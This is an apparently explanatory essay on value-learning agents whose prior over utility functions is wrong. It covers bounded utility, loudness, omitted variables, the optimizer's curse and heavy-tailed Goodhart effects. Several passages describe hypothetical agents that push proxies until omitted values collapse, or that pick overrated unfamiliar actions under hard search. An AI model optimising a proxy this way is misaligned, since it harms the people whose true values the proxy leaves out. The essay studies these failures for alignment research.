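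*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) considers a series of exchanges, each offering a much larger prize at a slightly higher risk of winning nothing. It shows that every theory of uncertain prospects has to accept one of three unattractive results. A reckless theory accepts every exchange and ends with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. A timid theory refuses some exchange because no prize, however large, would make up for a tiny increase in risk. A theory that avoids both results has to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that every exchange is an improvement but the final gamble is worse than the first prize.

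An upper limit on utility makes an expected utility maximiser timid, because once a prize is close to the limit, making it a million times better adds almost no utility. The limit also makes B finite, so the 2Bd bound applies again. However, this cures prior sensitivity only if the correct utility function has the same limit.

Suppose the designers in the catastrophe example cap every loss at 1,000. The agent then acts even with the correct probability of 1 in 10,000, because the expected harm under its capped utility function is 0.1. If a catastrophe really is worth −1,000,000, the expected loss from acting is still 90. The cap makes the agent insensitive to the probability, but it replaces an error in the prior with an error in the utility function. The cap would have to be about 100,000 or more for the agent to choose correctly at the correct probability.

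Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism has severe costs. One is that people who avoid it must either rank some structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or accept an "absurd sensitivity to tiny probability differences". This sensitivity is easiest to see with a rule that ignores every probability below 1 in a million. Under such a rule, a catastrophe with a probability of 1.01 in a million counts in full, while one with a probability of 0.99 in a million doesn't count at all. A tiny error in a probability near the cutoff can therefore remove a harm of any size from the calculation.

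Another problem is that the ranking of options depends on remote events that the choice cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. If a limit applies to the total value in the history of the world, the value of an extra happy life depends on how close the total already is to the limit. An agent would then need accurate beliefs about the distant past to decide what to do today.

These arguments show that a limit on utility determines which catastrophes the agent will risk, so designers cannot treat the limit as a mere mathematical convenience. The arguments do not show that utility is unbounded.

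### Scale and loudness

In the catastrophe example, the second utility function's stakes are 100,000 times those of the first, and the whole problem depends on that ratio. Preferences alone cannot determine the ratio, because if someone's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (the standard conditions for expected utility), then a utility function represents them, and so does every positive multiple of that function.

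Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, worked out what this freedom means for an agent with several candidate utility functions. Let s_i be the scale of candidate u_i. Let v_i be the same function after rescaling so that its worst value is 0 and its best is 1. Then u_i equals s_i v_i plus a constant, and the constant has no effect on the agent's choice. If p_i is the probability of candidate i, maximising the mixture utility is equivalent to maximising Σ_i L_i v_i, where

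L_i = p_i s_i / Σ_j p_j s_j.

Fallenstein and Stiennon call L_i the loudness of a candidate. The loudnesses add up to 1, like probabilities, and probability and scale affect the agent's decisions only through them. If two functions are equally probable but one has 100 times the scale of the other, the function with the larger scale has a loudness of 100/101. The agent acts as if both functions had the same scale and it were about 99 percent certain of that one.

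A change of units can cause a large loss even when the agent's probabilities are correct. Suppose the designers of the ticket program record the price column in cents rather than euros, so its values run from 0 to 1,000 while the speed column still runs from 0 to 10. If the program is correctly 90 percent certain that the user is in a hurry, it still buys the slow ticket, because that ticket's expected score is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and the express ticket's is 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the original scales, the slow ticket is worth 1 on average and the express 9, so the expected loss is 8.

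Loudness also explains why the error in the catastrophe example caused such a large loss. The catastrophic function has a loudness of 100/110, or about 0.91, under the reference belief, but only about 0.01 under the agent's belief. An error of 0.0001 in probability therefore becomes an error of 0.90 in loudness. When every function is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each function's values are weighted by its loudness, so designers learn more by checking the errors in loudness than the errors in probability.

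Evidence changes a function's loudness the same way it changes its probability. If an observation is three times as likely under one function as under another, it triples the ratio of the first function's loudness to the second's. A function that starts 100 times quieter than another needs five independent observations of that strength in its favor to become louder.

Unlike a degree of belief, loudness depends on how the designers rescale the functions, so a different method would give different loudnesses for the same choices. Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest that designers might as well try to choose good loudnesses directly, instead of choosing probability and scale separately. People have intuitions about probabilities, but Fallenstein and Stiennon argue that intuitions about scale are much less clear, because they require judging how strong the preferences in one function are compared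 with those in another. If that judgment is partly arbitrary, so is the loudness, however carefully somebody chose the probabilities.

The same ambiguity affects beliefs about facts. *Policy Alignment* gives the example of an agent that maximises love and appears to ignore evidence that love isn't real. An observer could say either that the agent gives a world without love a very low probability or that it doesn't care what happens in such a world. Both descriptions predict the same choices, a result the post credits to Jeffrey and Bolker. An assistant that learns only from people's choices therefore cannot separate their utilities from their beliefs.

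The post concludes that an assistant should not try to separate a person's beliefs from their utilities, but should do what the person would want given both. A commenter objected that an assistant that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if the person would disapprove because they don't know the numbers. The reply was that the person would approve if they had reason to trust the assistant's beliefs about lotteries. Without that trust, the proposal protects the person from the assistant's errors but not from their own.

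### Ways to set the scales

Designers who keep probability and scale separate need a rule for comparing utility functions. The simplest rule is to rescale every function to run from 0 to 1, which Fallenstein and Stiennon consider as one option. This removes the error caused by recording prices in cents. But it also makes every candidate's stakes equal, so in the catastrophe example a gain of 10 counts as much as a harm of 1,000,000. The agent then acts unless the probability of catastrophe exceeds one half. At the reference belief, the expected loss is again 90, even though the probabilities are correct.

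The 0-to-1 rule also depends on which outcomes the designers list. Suppose they add a helicopter to the list of ways to travel, although the program can never book it. The helicopter is worth 100 to a user in a hurry and 0 to one who wants a low price. After rescaling, the express is worth 0.1 in the speed column, while the slow train is still worth 1 in the price column. At even odds, the program now buys the slow ticket instead of the semi-fast one. If a utility function has no upper or lower limit, the rule gives no answer.

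Another method divides each function by its standard deviation across the options, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average. A single extreme value then usually matters less than under the 0-to-1 rule. But somebody has to choose how much weight each option gets in the standard deviation. If every option counts equally, selling the express under two names changes the spread of both columns, and therefore their influence, although the traveller's real choices are the same.

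Designers could also pick a benchmark that has positive value under every candidate function, such as a refund of ten euros, and rescale each function so that the benchmark is worth 1. This fails when the benchmark matters much more under some candidates than under others. A traveller in a great hurry may hardly care about ten euros. Setting the refund to 1 for that traveller could multiply the rest of the speed column by 100, which would give the speed function an unjustified amount of influence over the decision. If the benchmark is worth nothing under one of the candidates, rescaling would require dividing by zero.

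The remaining option is to rely on intuition. Fallenstein and Stiennon cite the philosopher William MacAskill, whose 2014 thesis argues that intuitions often give grounds for comparing how much is at stake under different moral views. They doubt that intuitions always do, especially when an agent is trying to learn someone else's utility function, because nothing in that person's choices makes their preferences "twice as strong" under one hypothesis as under another.

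All of these methods require a judgment about how much each candidate goal should count. They resemble methods for combining different people's preferences, but Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that an agent uncertain about its goal can look for evidence about which candidate is right, whereas people's conflicting interests are not competing hypotheses.

### Variables that the prior leaves out

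When an agent's weights or scales are wrong, every relevant consideration still has some influence on it. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes these errors from outright omissions in a model he uses to compare averaging over utility functions with worst-case rules.

The model has three groups of variables. Valuable variables add to utility roughly in proportion to their amount. Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, must stay above zero, or everything valuable loses its worth. Disastrous variables do little harm while positive and enormous harm when very negative. For example, positive values could represent low levels of suffering, and negative values extreme suffering.

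The agent knows which variables might belong to each group but not which of them really matter. Group i has N_i variables, of which n_i matter. Let σ be one way of picking the variables that matter, with σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ as the picks from the three groups. Utility under that pick is

U_σ = (Σ_{v∈σ₁} v) × Π_{v∈σ₂} H(v) − Σ_{v∈σ₃} e^(−v),

where H(v) is 1 if v is positive and 0 otherwise. The first factor adds up the valuable variables. The product of the H terms turns that sum into 0 if any necessary variable is zero or negative. The last term is the harm from the disastrous variables, which grows exponentially as they fall.

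If every pick is equally likely, a variable in group i matters with probability n_i/N_i. The mixture utility therefore weights each valuable variable by n₁/N₁. Letting one necessary variable go negative while the others stay positive multiplies the valuable part by 1 − n₂/N₂. Each disastrous variable adds a harm of (n₃/N₃)e^(−v).

Small errors in the numbers n_i only change these weights. Suppose one variable has a probability of 0.25 of being necessary, but the designers put it at 0.20. An agent with the correct weight would let the variable go negative only if everything else became at least 33 percent more valuable, while the agent with the wrong weight requires only 25 percent. The error therefore affects the choice only for gains between 25 and 33 percent, and the loss is at most about 6 percent of the value at stake. If the designers leave out the variable, the agent will sacrifice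 it for any gain at all, losing up to 25 percent on average and everything if the variable turns out to be necessary.

The contrast is much greater with disastrous variables. Suppose one such variable has a 0.2 probability of mattering, and the agent gains 1,000 in other value for each unit it lowers the variable below zero. The agent can lower the variable by at most 20 units. If it weights the variable by w, it stops at ln(1,000/w) units, where the marginal harm equals the marginal gain.

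| Agent's weight on the variable | Units below zero | Expected utility under the reference belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.8 | 7,324 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 8.5 | 7,517 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 7,210 |
| 0.02 | 10.8 | 820 |
| 0.002 | 13.1 | −86,878 |
| 0 (left out) | 20 | about −97 million |

Doubling or halving the correct weight reduces utility by less than 5 percent of what is achievable. This supports Armstrong's claim that designers can be somewhat careless about the weights as long as they don't miss any variables. But a weight that is ten times too small destroys almost all of the benefit, and one that is a hundred times too small causes serious harm.

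If the correct probability is 0.01, leaving out the variable is an error of only 0.01 in total variation distance, the usual measure, but the expected loss is still about 4.8 million.

Putting a variable in the wrong group can be as bad as leaving it out. Suppose the designers list the disastrous variable as merely valuable, so that the agent loses 1 for each unit the variable falls. The agent still gains 1,000 per unit, so it lowers the variable by the full 20 units, as it would if the variable were missing. The designers gave the variable a positive weight but were wrong about how the harm grows as it falls.

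The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned informally that a system optimising a function of only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a formal version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility increases with each one. Each attribute has a minimum value, and limited resources prevent the agent from raising all of them indefinitely. The person gives the agent a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent steadily increases the proxy towards its highest achievable value.

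Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with values of 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total utility of 18. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises utility, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can keep rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two attributes are 0, by which point utility has fallen to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

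The loss in this example is modest because lowering attributes below zero would not free any more resources. The theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of achievable states with utility of at least u is compact (here, closed and limited in extent). Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given u or lower, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe compactness as meaning that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

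The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among all states with a utility of at least u. If an omitted attribute can still fall, the agent can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy is now higher than in any state with a utility of at least u, so the new state must have a utility below u. An agent that pushes the proxy to its highest value must eventually reach such states. The argument works for any weights on the attributes in the proxy, so adjusting those weights cannot prevent the loss.

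Two small examples show the difference compactness makes. Suppose the attributes are x and y, their sum cannot exceed 0, and the proxy is x alone.

- If utility is x + y, the agent can raise x and lower y by the same amount forever without changing utility. The set of acceptable states extends without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply and the omission costs nothing.
- If utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), each attribute matters more as it gets scarcer. Utility starts at −2 when both are 0. If y can fall to −10, utility falls to about −22,000, and if y can fall to −20, it falls to about −485 million.

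Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that guarantees compactness. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and every extra unit of an attribute must use at least some minimum amount of resources. Returns must also diminish, meaning that the utility gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. In the budget example, diminishing returns limited the loss from a slightly wrong weight by keeping the agent from moving all its resources to one good. When the proxy leaves out an attribute, diminishing returns make the loss large, because the last units the agent takes from that attribute are the ones that matter most.

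NeurIPS reviewers questioned how much the theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) adds. In the published reviews, one wrote that assuming utility and resource use rise with every attribute was "doing a lot of work", and that many of the results restated simple intuitions. Another thought it obvious that a utility function with missing attributes can lead to large losses. A third objected that engineers build today's systems for specific tasks and test their objectives before relying on them.

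The first two objections are fair criticisms of the conclusion, but the conditions are still useful because they identify harmless omissions. Leaving out an attribute is safe in this model if the attribute doesn't compete for resources with anything in the proxy, or if its lowest possible value is tolerable. The objection about testing is weaker when the harm appears late. In the recommendation example, utility rises from 18 to 20 before it falls, so the proxy would appear to work in a short test.

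A prior over utility functions could avoid the problem by giving every attribute at least a little weight. In the second of the two small cases, an agent that gives the harm from y only a hundredth of its correct weight stops when x is about 2.3 and y about −2.3. Utility then falls from −2 to about −10, rather than to −22,000 or worse. But designers can give weight only to variables they have thought of, so Armstrong has looked for ways to let an agent add new variables as its knowledge and power grow.

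## Why do errors cost more when the agent searches over more actions?

An agent that compares a thousand actions is more likely to find an excellent one than an agent that compares ten, but it is also more likely to find one that it badly overrates. Extra actions never lower the expected utility of its choice when its belief is correct, because the agent can always reject them, but they can lower it greatly when the belief is wrong.

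### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the estimate for the chosen action is still too high on average.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The average disappointment grows to about 1.5 with 10 such options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

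The proof compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, which on average equals the best option's true value. No option has a higher true value than the best one, so on average the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its own true value.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ more in value, because errors are then less likely to change which option the agent picks. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced.

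| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. An error in their simulation had led them to report a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

Errors cause a loss only when they change which action the agent takes. When all three options are worth 0, the agent is disappointed because it expected more, but it loses nothing by its choice.

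### How a correct prior removes the bias

When an agent is unsure of its goal, the estimates may be scores from a proxy for the true utility function. Each candidate utility function is a list of possible true values, one for each action, so a prior over utility functions is a prior over such lists.

In a simple case, the true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each action's score is its true value plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance s². By Bayes' rule, the expected true value v of an action with score y is

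E[v | y] = y / (1 + s²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the prior mean, and it pulls noisier scores more strongly. Suppose there are 100 actions and s² = 1. The highest score averages about 3.5, but the action with that score is worth only about 1.8 on average. An agent with the correct prior halves the score and expects 1.8, so on average it is not disappointed.

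Picking the action with the highest score does not bias this estimate, because the shrunk score is the average true value of an action with that score, and the other actions' scores add no information about that value. The *AISC team report* argues more generally that if the true utility function comes from the distribution the agent believes in, the value the agent expects from its chosen action is correct on average.

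Companies that run many online experiments face the same problem, usually called the "winner's curse". They launch the product changes that test best, and the results overstate what those changes achieve. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments and kept only those whose results passed a significance threshold. The raw estimates for these experiments were too high, while estimates shrunk with the correct prior had no bias.

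*SAGE* (2026) applies shrinkage to an automated search for better prompts for a language model. It fits all the candidate changes with a single prior, which has a mean improvement of 1.02 percent and a standard deviation of 1.88 percent. Because the measurement noise is larger than that standard deviation, the method moves each measured improvement more than halfway toward the mean.

The bias disappears only on average over the prior. If an agent with the variance-1 prior faces three options that all happen to be worth 0, halving the scores still leaves an average disappointment of 0.42. When the true values are unusually far apart, the agent expects too little, which offsets this disappointment. According to Mudd and colleagues, a company that tests many different changes needs no correction beyond a good prior, but one that tests a single change repeatedly and looks only at the successful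 tests needs a further correction, because the change has the same true effect every time.

### How a wrong prior brings it back

Suppose the agent believes that the error variance is 0.25 when it is really 1. It multiplies every score by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so among 100 actions it expects its choice to be worth about 2.8, when the average is about 1.8. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the agent still takes the best action it could have identified. Its mistaken belief matters only when it compares that action with something it values in another way. For example, it would usually turn down a guaranteed 2 in favor of an action worth about 1.8 on average.

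A wrong error variance does much more harm when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the agent has to choose between these two actions.

| | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 8 |
| True error variance | 0.25 | 99 |
| Expected value with the correct variance | 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 | 8 / 100 = 0.08 |
| Expected value if the agent believes the risky action's variance is 1 | 1.6 | 8 / 2 = 4 |

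With the correct variances, the agent takes the safe action. If it believes the risky action's error variance is 1, it takes the risky action, and its expected loss is 1.52. The agent shrinks the risky score by half when it should shrink it by 99 percent.

The expected loss grows as the agent searches over more actions. Suppose 1 percent of the actions are risky and the rest are safe, with the same error variances as before. If the agent believes that every action is safe, it picks the action with the highest score. An agent with the correct belief would effectively choose only among the safe actions.

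| Number of actions | Chance of picking a risky action | Expected value of the pick | Expected value with the correct belief | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 1.41 | 2.24 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.19 | 2.90 | 2.71 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.25 | 3.44 | 3.19 |

The agent's belief is right about 99 percent of the actions in every row. Going from 100 actions to 1,000 raises what a well-informed agent could achieve, but eliminates most of what this agent achieves. With 100 actions, the one risky action often scores low, so the agent ignores it. When there are 1,000, at least one of the ten risky actions almost always scores higher than all the safe ones.

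### Small errors about many actions

The bound of 2Bd on the expected loss does not depend on the number of actions, but it is consistent with errors causing larger losses when the agent searches over more actions. Here d is the total variation distance between beliefs about the whole utility function, which cover the values of all the actions together. This distance can be large even when the agent's belief about each action's value is almost right.

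Suppose each action has a 0.1 percent chance of a fault that the agent's belief rules out, such as a software bug that gives a worthless action a very high score. For one action, the distance between the agent's belief and the reference belief is only 0.001. With n independent actions, the chance that at least one has the fault is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of actions | Chance that at least one has the fault |
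|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The agent gives this event zero probability, so d is 0.63 with 1,000 actions. The bound is then 1.26B, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed B. The bound first exceeds B at 693 actions.

The size of the loss depends on how the agent chooses its action, not only on the distance. An agent that picked one of the 1,000 actions at random would pick a faulty one only 0.1 percent of the time. A maximiser picks a faulty action whenever there is one, because the fault produces the highest score, so it ends up with a worthless action 63 percent of the time.

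The calculation holds only if the faults are independent. If a single broken sensor would corrupt all the scores, the chance of a fault stays at 0.1 percent however many actions there are. The number of actions also doesn't matter when the agent is unsure about only one thing. If the ticket program from earlier compares a thousand trains but is unsure only whether to use the price column or the speed column, an error of 0.10 in that one probability is still a distance of 0.10.

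### When a high score is a bad sign

In the table of safe and risky actions, an agent with the correct belief could tell which actions were risky, but often an agent cannot tell. Fischer and colleagues simulated several cases of this kind at AI Safety Camp. They drew a true value and an error independently for each action, then computed the average true value at each proxy score.

In one model, each action's error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation drawn at random from an exponential distribution. As the score increases, the expected true value first rises and then falls back towards the prior mean. It falls because a very high score is more likely to come from an action with an unusually wide error distribution than from an unusually good action.

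The safe and risky actions show the same pattern. Suppose again that 1 percent of actions are risky, but nobody can tell which. The last column of the table shows what an agent would expect if it thought only one action in a million was risky.

| Score | Chance that the action is risky | Expected true value | Value expected by the mistaken agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 3.5 | 12% | 2.45 | 2.80 |
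| 5 | 96% | 0.22 | 3.99 |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Given the choice between a score of 3.5 and a score of 5, an agent with the correct belief takes the 3.5. The mistaken agent takes the 5 and has an expected loss of 2.23, even though the probability it assigns to each action being risky is off by only about 0.01. A score of 8 is strong enough evidence of risk to overcome even the mistaken agent's one-in-a-million prior. Scores are dangerous when they are high enough to attract the agent but too low to make it suspicious. The chance that at least one action scores above 5 rises from 3 percent among 10 actions to 95 percent among 1,000.

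The problem can also occur at moderate scores. In a model that Fischer and colleagues call "Goodhart's rollercoaster", errors cluster tightly around −1, 0 and 1, and the expected true value rises and falls several times as the score increases. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 probably means a true value of about 0.4 with almost no error, while a score of 0.6 probably means a true value of about −0.4 with an error of about 1.

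Fischer and colleagues' last model has safe actions, whose proxy scores track true utility, and unsafe actions, whose scores barely track it. An agent that knew this could avoid the unsafe actions. When the agent instead used an estimated belief that treated both kinds alike, the expected true value again fell at the highest scores. They describe this as a second level of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for when it is optimised. Expected utility under the agent's belief is itself a proxy for expected utility under the ideal belief, so an agent that maximises it favours actions that its belief overrates. The researchers still hope that Bayesian reasoning helps, because the gap between the two expected utilities may be smaller than the gap between the raw proxy and true utility.

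All of these models use distributions chosen for illustration. The models show how a wrong prior can make extra search harmful, but not how often real proxies behave this way.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether very high scores can be trusted depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studies a score U that is the sum of the true utility V and an independent error X. It models optimisation as drawing an action at random from those whose score is at least t, so a higher t means a harder search.

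- If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential curve, as it does when the error is normal or bounded, the average of V rises without limit as t rises. This assumes that V itself has no upper limit.
- If X has a heavy tail, which falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average of V falls back to its average over all actions. The search ends up achieving nothing.

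This is because light and heavy tails produce large totals in different ways. Suppose V and X are both normal with a variance of 1, and the score is 6. A value of 3 and an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 6, so a high score usually reflects some real value. Now suppose both have a heavy-tailed density proportional to e^(−√|x|). One contribution of 6 is then nearly three times as likely as two of 3, and one of 100 is about 63 times as likely as two of 50. A very high score therefore comes almost entirely from one source, which is nearly always whichever of the error and the true utility has the heavier tail.

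In the harmful case, the average of V rises with moderate selection and falls only when the agent searches harder, so a designer who tests a weak optimiser may see nothing wrong. Direct checks of the proxy can also miss an error. If the error affects one action in a million, a designer who compares scores with true values for 1,000 actions will probably not see it, but an agent that searches a billion actions will encounter it about a thousand times.

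An agent that is unsure about the tails can't just default to the more cautious assumption about very high scores, because shrinking estimates too much can also cause losses. Mudd and colleagues simulated experiments in which the true effects had heavy tails but the prior was normal. In the most extreme cases, the shrunk estimates were worse than the raw ones, because real successes were discounted as noise. In an earlier version of this work, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) noted that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the prior when people select on the results.

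Their solution is to shrink large estimates proportionally less. They tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants, comparing each estimate with the result of the repeat. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12 percent relative to the raw estimates, and their method reduced it by 21 percent.

The same method can fail badly when the errors are large. With its formula and a global prior variance of 1, a risky action with a score of 20 and an error variance of 99 gets an estimate of about 10. If true values are normal with a variance of 1, the action is worth 0.2 on average. A score far above the rest suggests a high true value if true values have the heavier tail, but a large error if errors do, so the prior has to be right about which tail is heavier.

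### When errors depend on true value

Thomas and Kwa's results assume that the error is independent of true utility, V. Under this assumption, selecting actions with a high score is never worse on average than choosing at random, because for any fixed error, a higher score means a higher true utility.

One commenter objected that "catastrophic" was too strong a word for such an outcome. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed it from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model losing one skill while learning another. They added that a random outcome could still be a disaster if the agent is very capable, because the agent might put the world into a random state.

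A reviewer of the post found the independence assumption implausible. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with many more lifelike dolls than people. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not one that contains "superhumanly clever manipulation". In both cases the proxy fails in particular situations, and a powerful search may lead the agent to them.

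When errors are not independent of true value, even errors that look harmless can ruin the result. In an example that Kwa gave later, V is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore perfectly accurate for the best actions, yet the agent does worse than if every action had the variance-4 error. In that case, the expected true value would be a fifth of the score and would keep rising with it. In Kwa's example, a score of 10 almost always comes from a mediocre action with a large positive error, because actions worth 10 are much rarer. As the score rises, the average of V tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa suggested, because actions worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, the gains from further search stop.

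The outcome can also be much worse than random. In an exercise, Thomas and Kwa ask for a proxy that is unbiased at every level of true value but still leads an agent that searches hard to choose terrible actions. One such proxy scores actions of positive value correctly. For an action of negative value v, it gives a score of v² half the time and makes an equally large error in the other direction the other half. An action worth −10 has an even chance of scoring 100. If the probability of a value falls exponentially with its magnitude, actions worth −10 are vastly more common than actions worth 100, so an agent that looks for scores of at least 100 will get an average value of about −11.

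*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal determines which form occurs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the heavy-tail analysis to agents that are penalized for departing from a trusted model's behavior.

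### Does averaging over goals solve the problem?

Averaging over many utility functions might be safer for an agent than optimising a single imperfect one. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presented Bayesian reasoning as the cure for predictable disappointment. Demski once made a similar claim, but he withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

Part of his argument concerns calibration. An agent is calibrated if its estimates match the results on average, so that no simple rule, such as "subtract a tenth from every high estimate", would improve them. Suppose actions that the agent values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would notice this and lower those estimates, and its top choices would then be actions it values at around 0.989. A Bayesian agent with a wrong prior may never make this correction, because it may have no hypothesis that describes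 the pattern. But an agent can learn to correct only the kinds of estimate it has often seen fail, so calibration offers little protection against extreme actions that nobody has tried.

Demski also doubts that averaging protects the true utility function, even if the agent's list includes it. The weight w that the agent gives this function sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the others, but does not reserve a share of the results for it. Demski argues that w has to be more than 1/2 to guarantee that the agent gives the true function any consideration.

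A short calculation shows where the 1/2 comes from. Rescale every candidate to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that some action is worth 1 under the true function. That action scores at least w in the mixture. An action worth u under the true function scores at most wu + (1 − w), which happens when all the other candidates give it 1. The agent will choose the second action only if wu + (1 − w) is at least w, so

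u ≥ (2w − 1) / w.

If the agent gives the true function a weight of w = 0.9, the action it chooses is guaranteed to achieve at least 0.89 of that function's maximum. At w = 0.6 the guarantee falls to a third, and at w = 0.5 or below it is zero. For example, at w = 0.4, an action worth 0 under the true function and 1 under all the others scores 0.6. The agent prefers it to an action worth 1 under the true function and 0 under the others, which scores 0.4, and to a compromise worth 0.55 under every function, which scores 0.55.

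When the weights are correct, this choice is still the best one on average, so the calculation concerns only realised loss. It also describes a worst case, which requires an action that is excellent under every other candidate and terrible under the true one. A handful of actions may not include one like this, but Demski worries that a powerful search may find one, and that nobody can call this unlikely without assuming something about what highly optimised actions look like.

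He accepts that the real situation should be better than the worst case. Candidates with substantial weight all fit the same evidence about what people want, so they should agree about familiar actions. But they may disagree widely about unfamiliar actions, and there are many more of those. The action with the highest average score may therefore be an unfamiliar one that most candidates rate extremely highly and a few rate as terrible. Unfamiliar actions would then have the widest errors and the highest scores, like the risky actions in the earlier tables.

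Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied in the comments that the 1/2 threshold holds only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) illustrates the linear case with an agent that must choose a lever without knowing which one pays out, and never learns the result. Its best policy is to pull the lever most likely to pay out every time, even if that lever is only slightly more likely than the rest. With diminishing returns, as in the earlier budget example, a utility function with a weight of 0.01 still receives 1 percent of the budget.

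Armstrong expects human values to have diminishing returns, with steep losses if some key variable runs out, as in his model of necessary and disastrous variables. His reply is correct within limits, but it makes other parts of the prior harder to specify, because the designers have to list every key variable and describe how steeply the losses grow. Steep losses also protect a function with a small weight only by giving it an enormous scale near the point of disaster, which makes the agent sensitive to small errors in probability again.

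Demski agreed that further assumptions are necessary but was reluctant to make them about resources. He hoped to rely instead on the overlap between candidates that have learned from the same data, though he thought this was probably not enough. He also mentioned combining the candidates differently, by raising each one to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. In the example with w = 0.4, the two lopsided actions then score 0 and the compromise scores 0.55, so the agent picks the compromise.

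Maximising this product is the same as maximising the weighted average of the candidates' logarithms, so the rule imposes diminishing returns whether or not the true utility function has them. It never drives one candidate to zero to benefit the others if some action keeps them all above zero. But it gives the same protection to a candidate that the designers included by mistake, however small its weight. The result also depends on which outcome counts as zero under each function, a choice that makes no difference to an ordinary average. Demski expected the rule to have its own problems and offered it only to show that alternatives exist.

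Another commenter argued that the agent should never reach this point, because if a plan scores very badly under even one plausible candidate, the agent has a good reason to ask people about it before carrying it out. Demski replied that asking has diminishing returns. Eventually, the remaining candidates may differ only in ways that no available evidence can settle, and the agent will then optimise fully for whatever mixture is left.

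## Can evidence or human correction repair a wrong prior?

An agent can collect evidence by asking people, and evidence can correct even a badly wrong prior. For this to work, the prior must give the right utility function some probability, and the agent must keep receiving observations that are more likely under that function than under the others.

Suppose the ticket program gives the speed column a probability of 1 in 1,000. The user is in a hurry and makes independent remarks, each three times as likely from somebody in a hurry as from somebody saving money. Each remark triples the odds on speed, so the probability passes 99 percent after 11 remarks. A program that started at 1 in a million would need 17. Starting with a probability a thousand times smaller adds only six remarks because it lowers the odds just once, and every remark triples them.

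Statisticians say that the data wash out the prior, but they disagree about how far to rely on this. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* quotes both sides. Edwards, Lindman and Savage held that data often make the details of the prior irrelevant in practice, while A. W. F. Edwards (a different Edwards) wrote of this argument that "the less said about this 'defence' the better."

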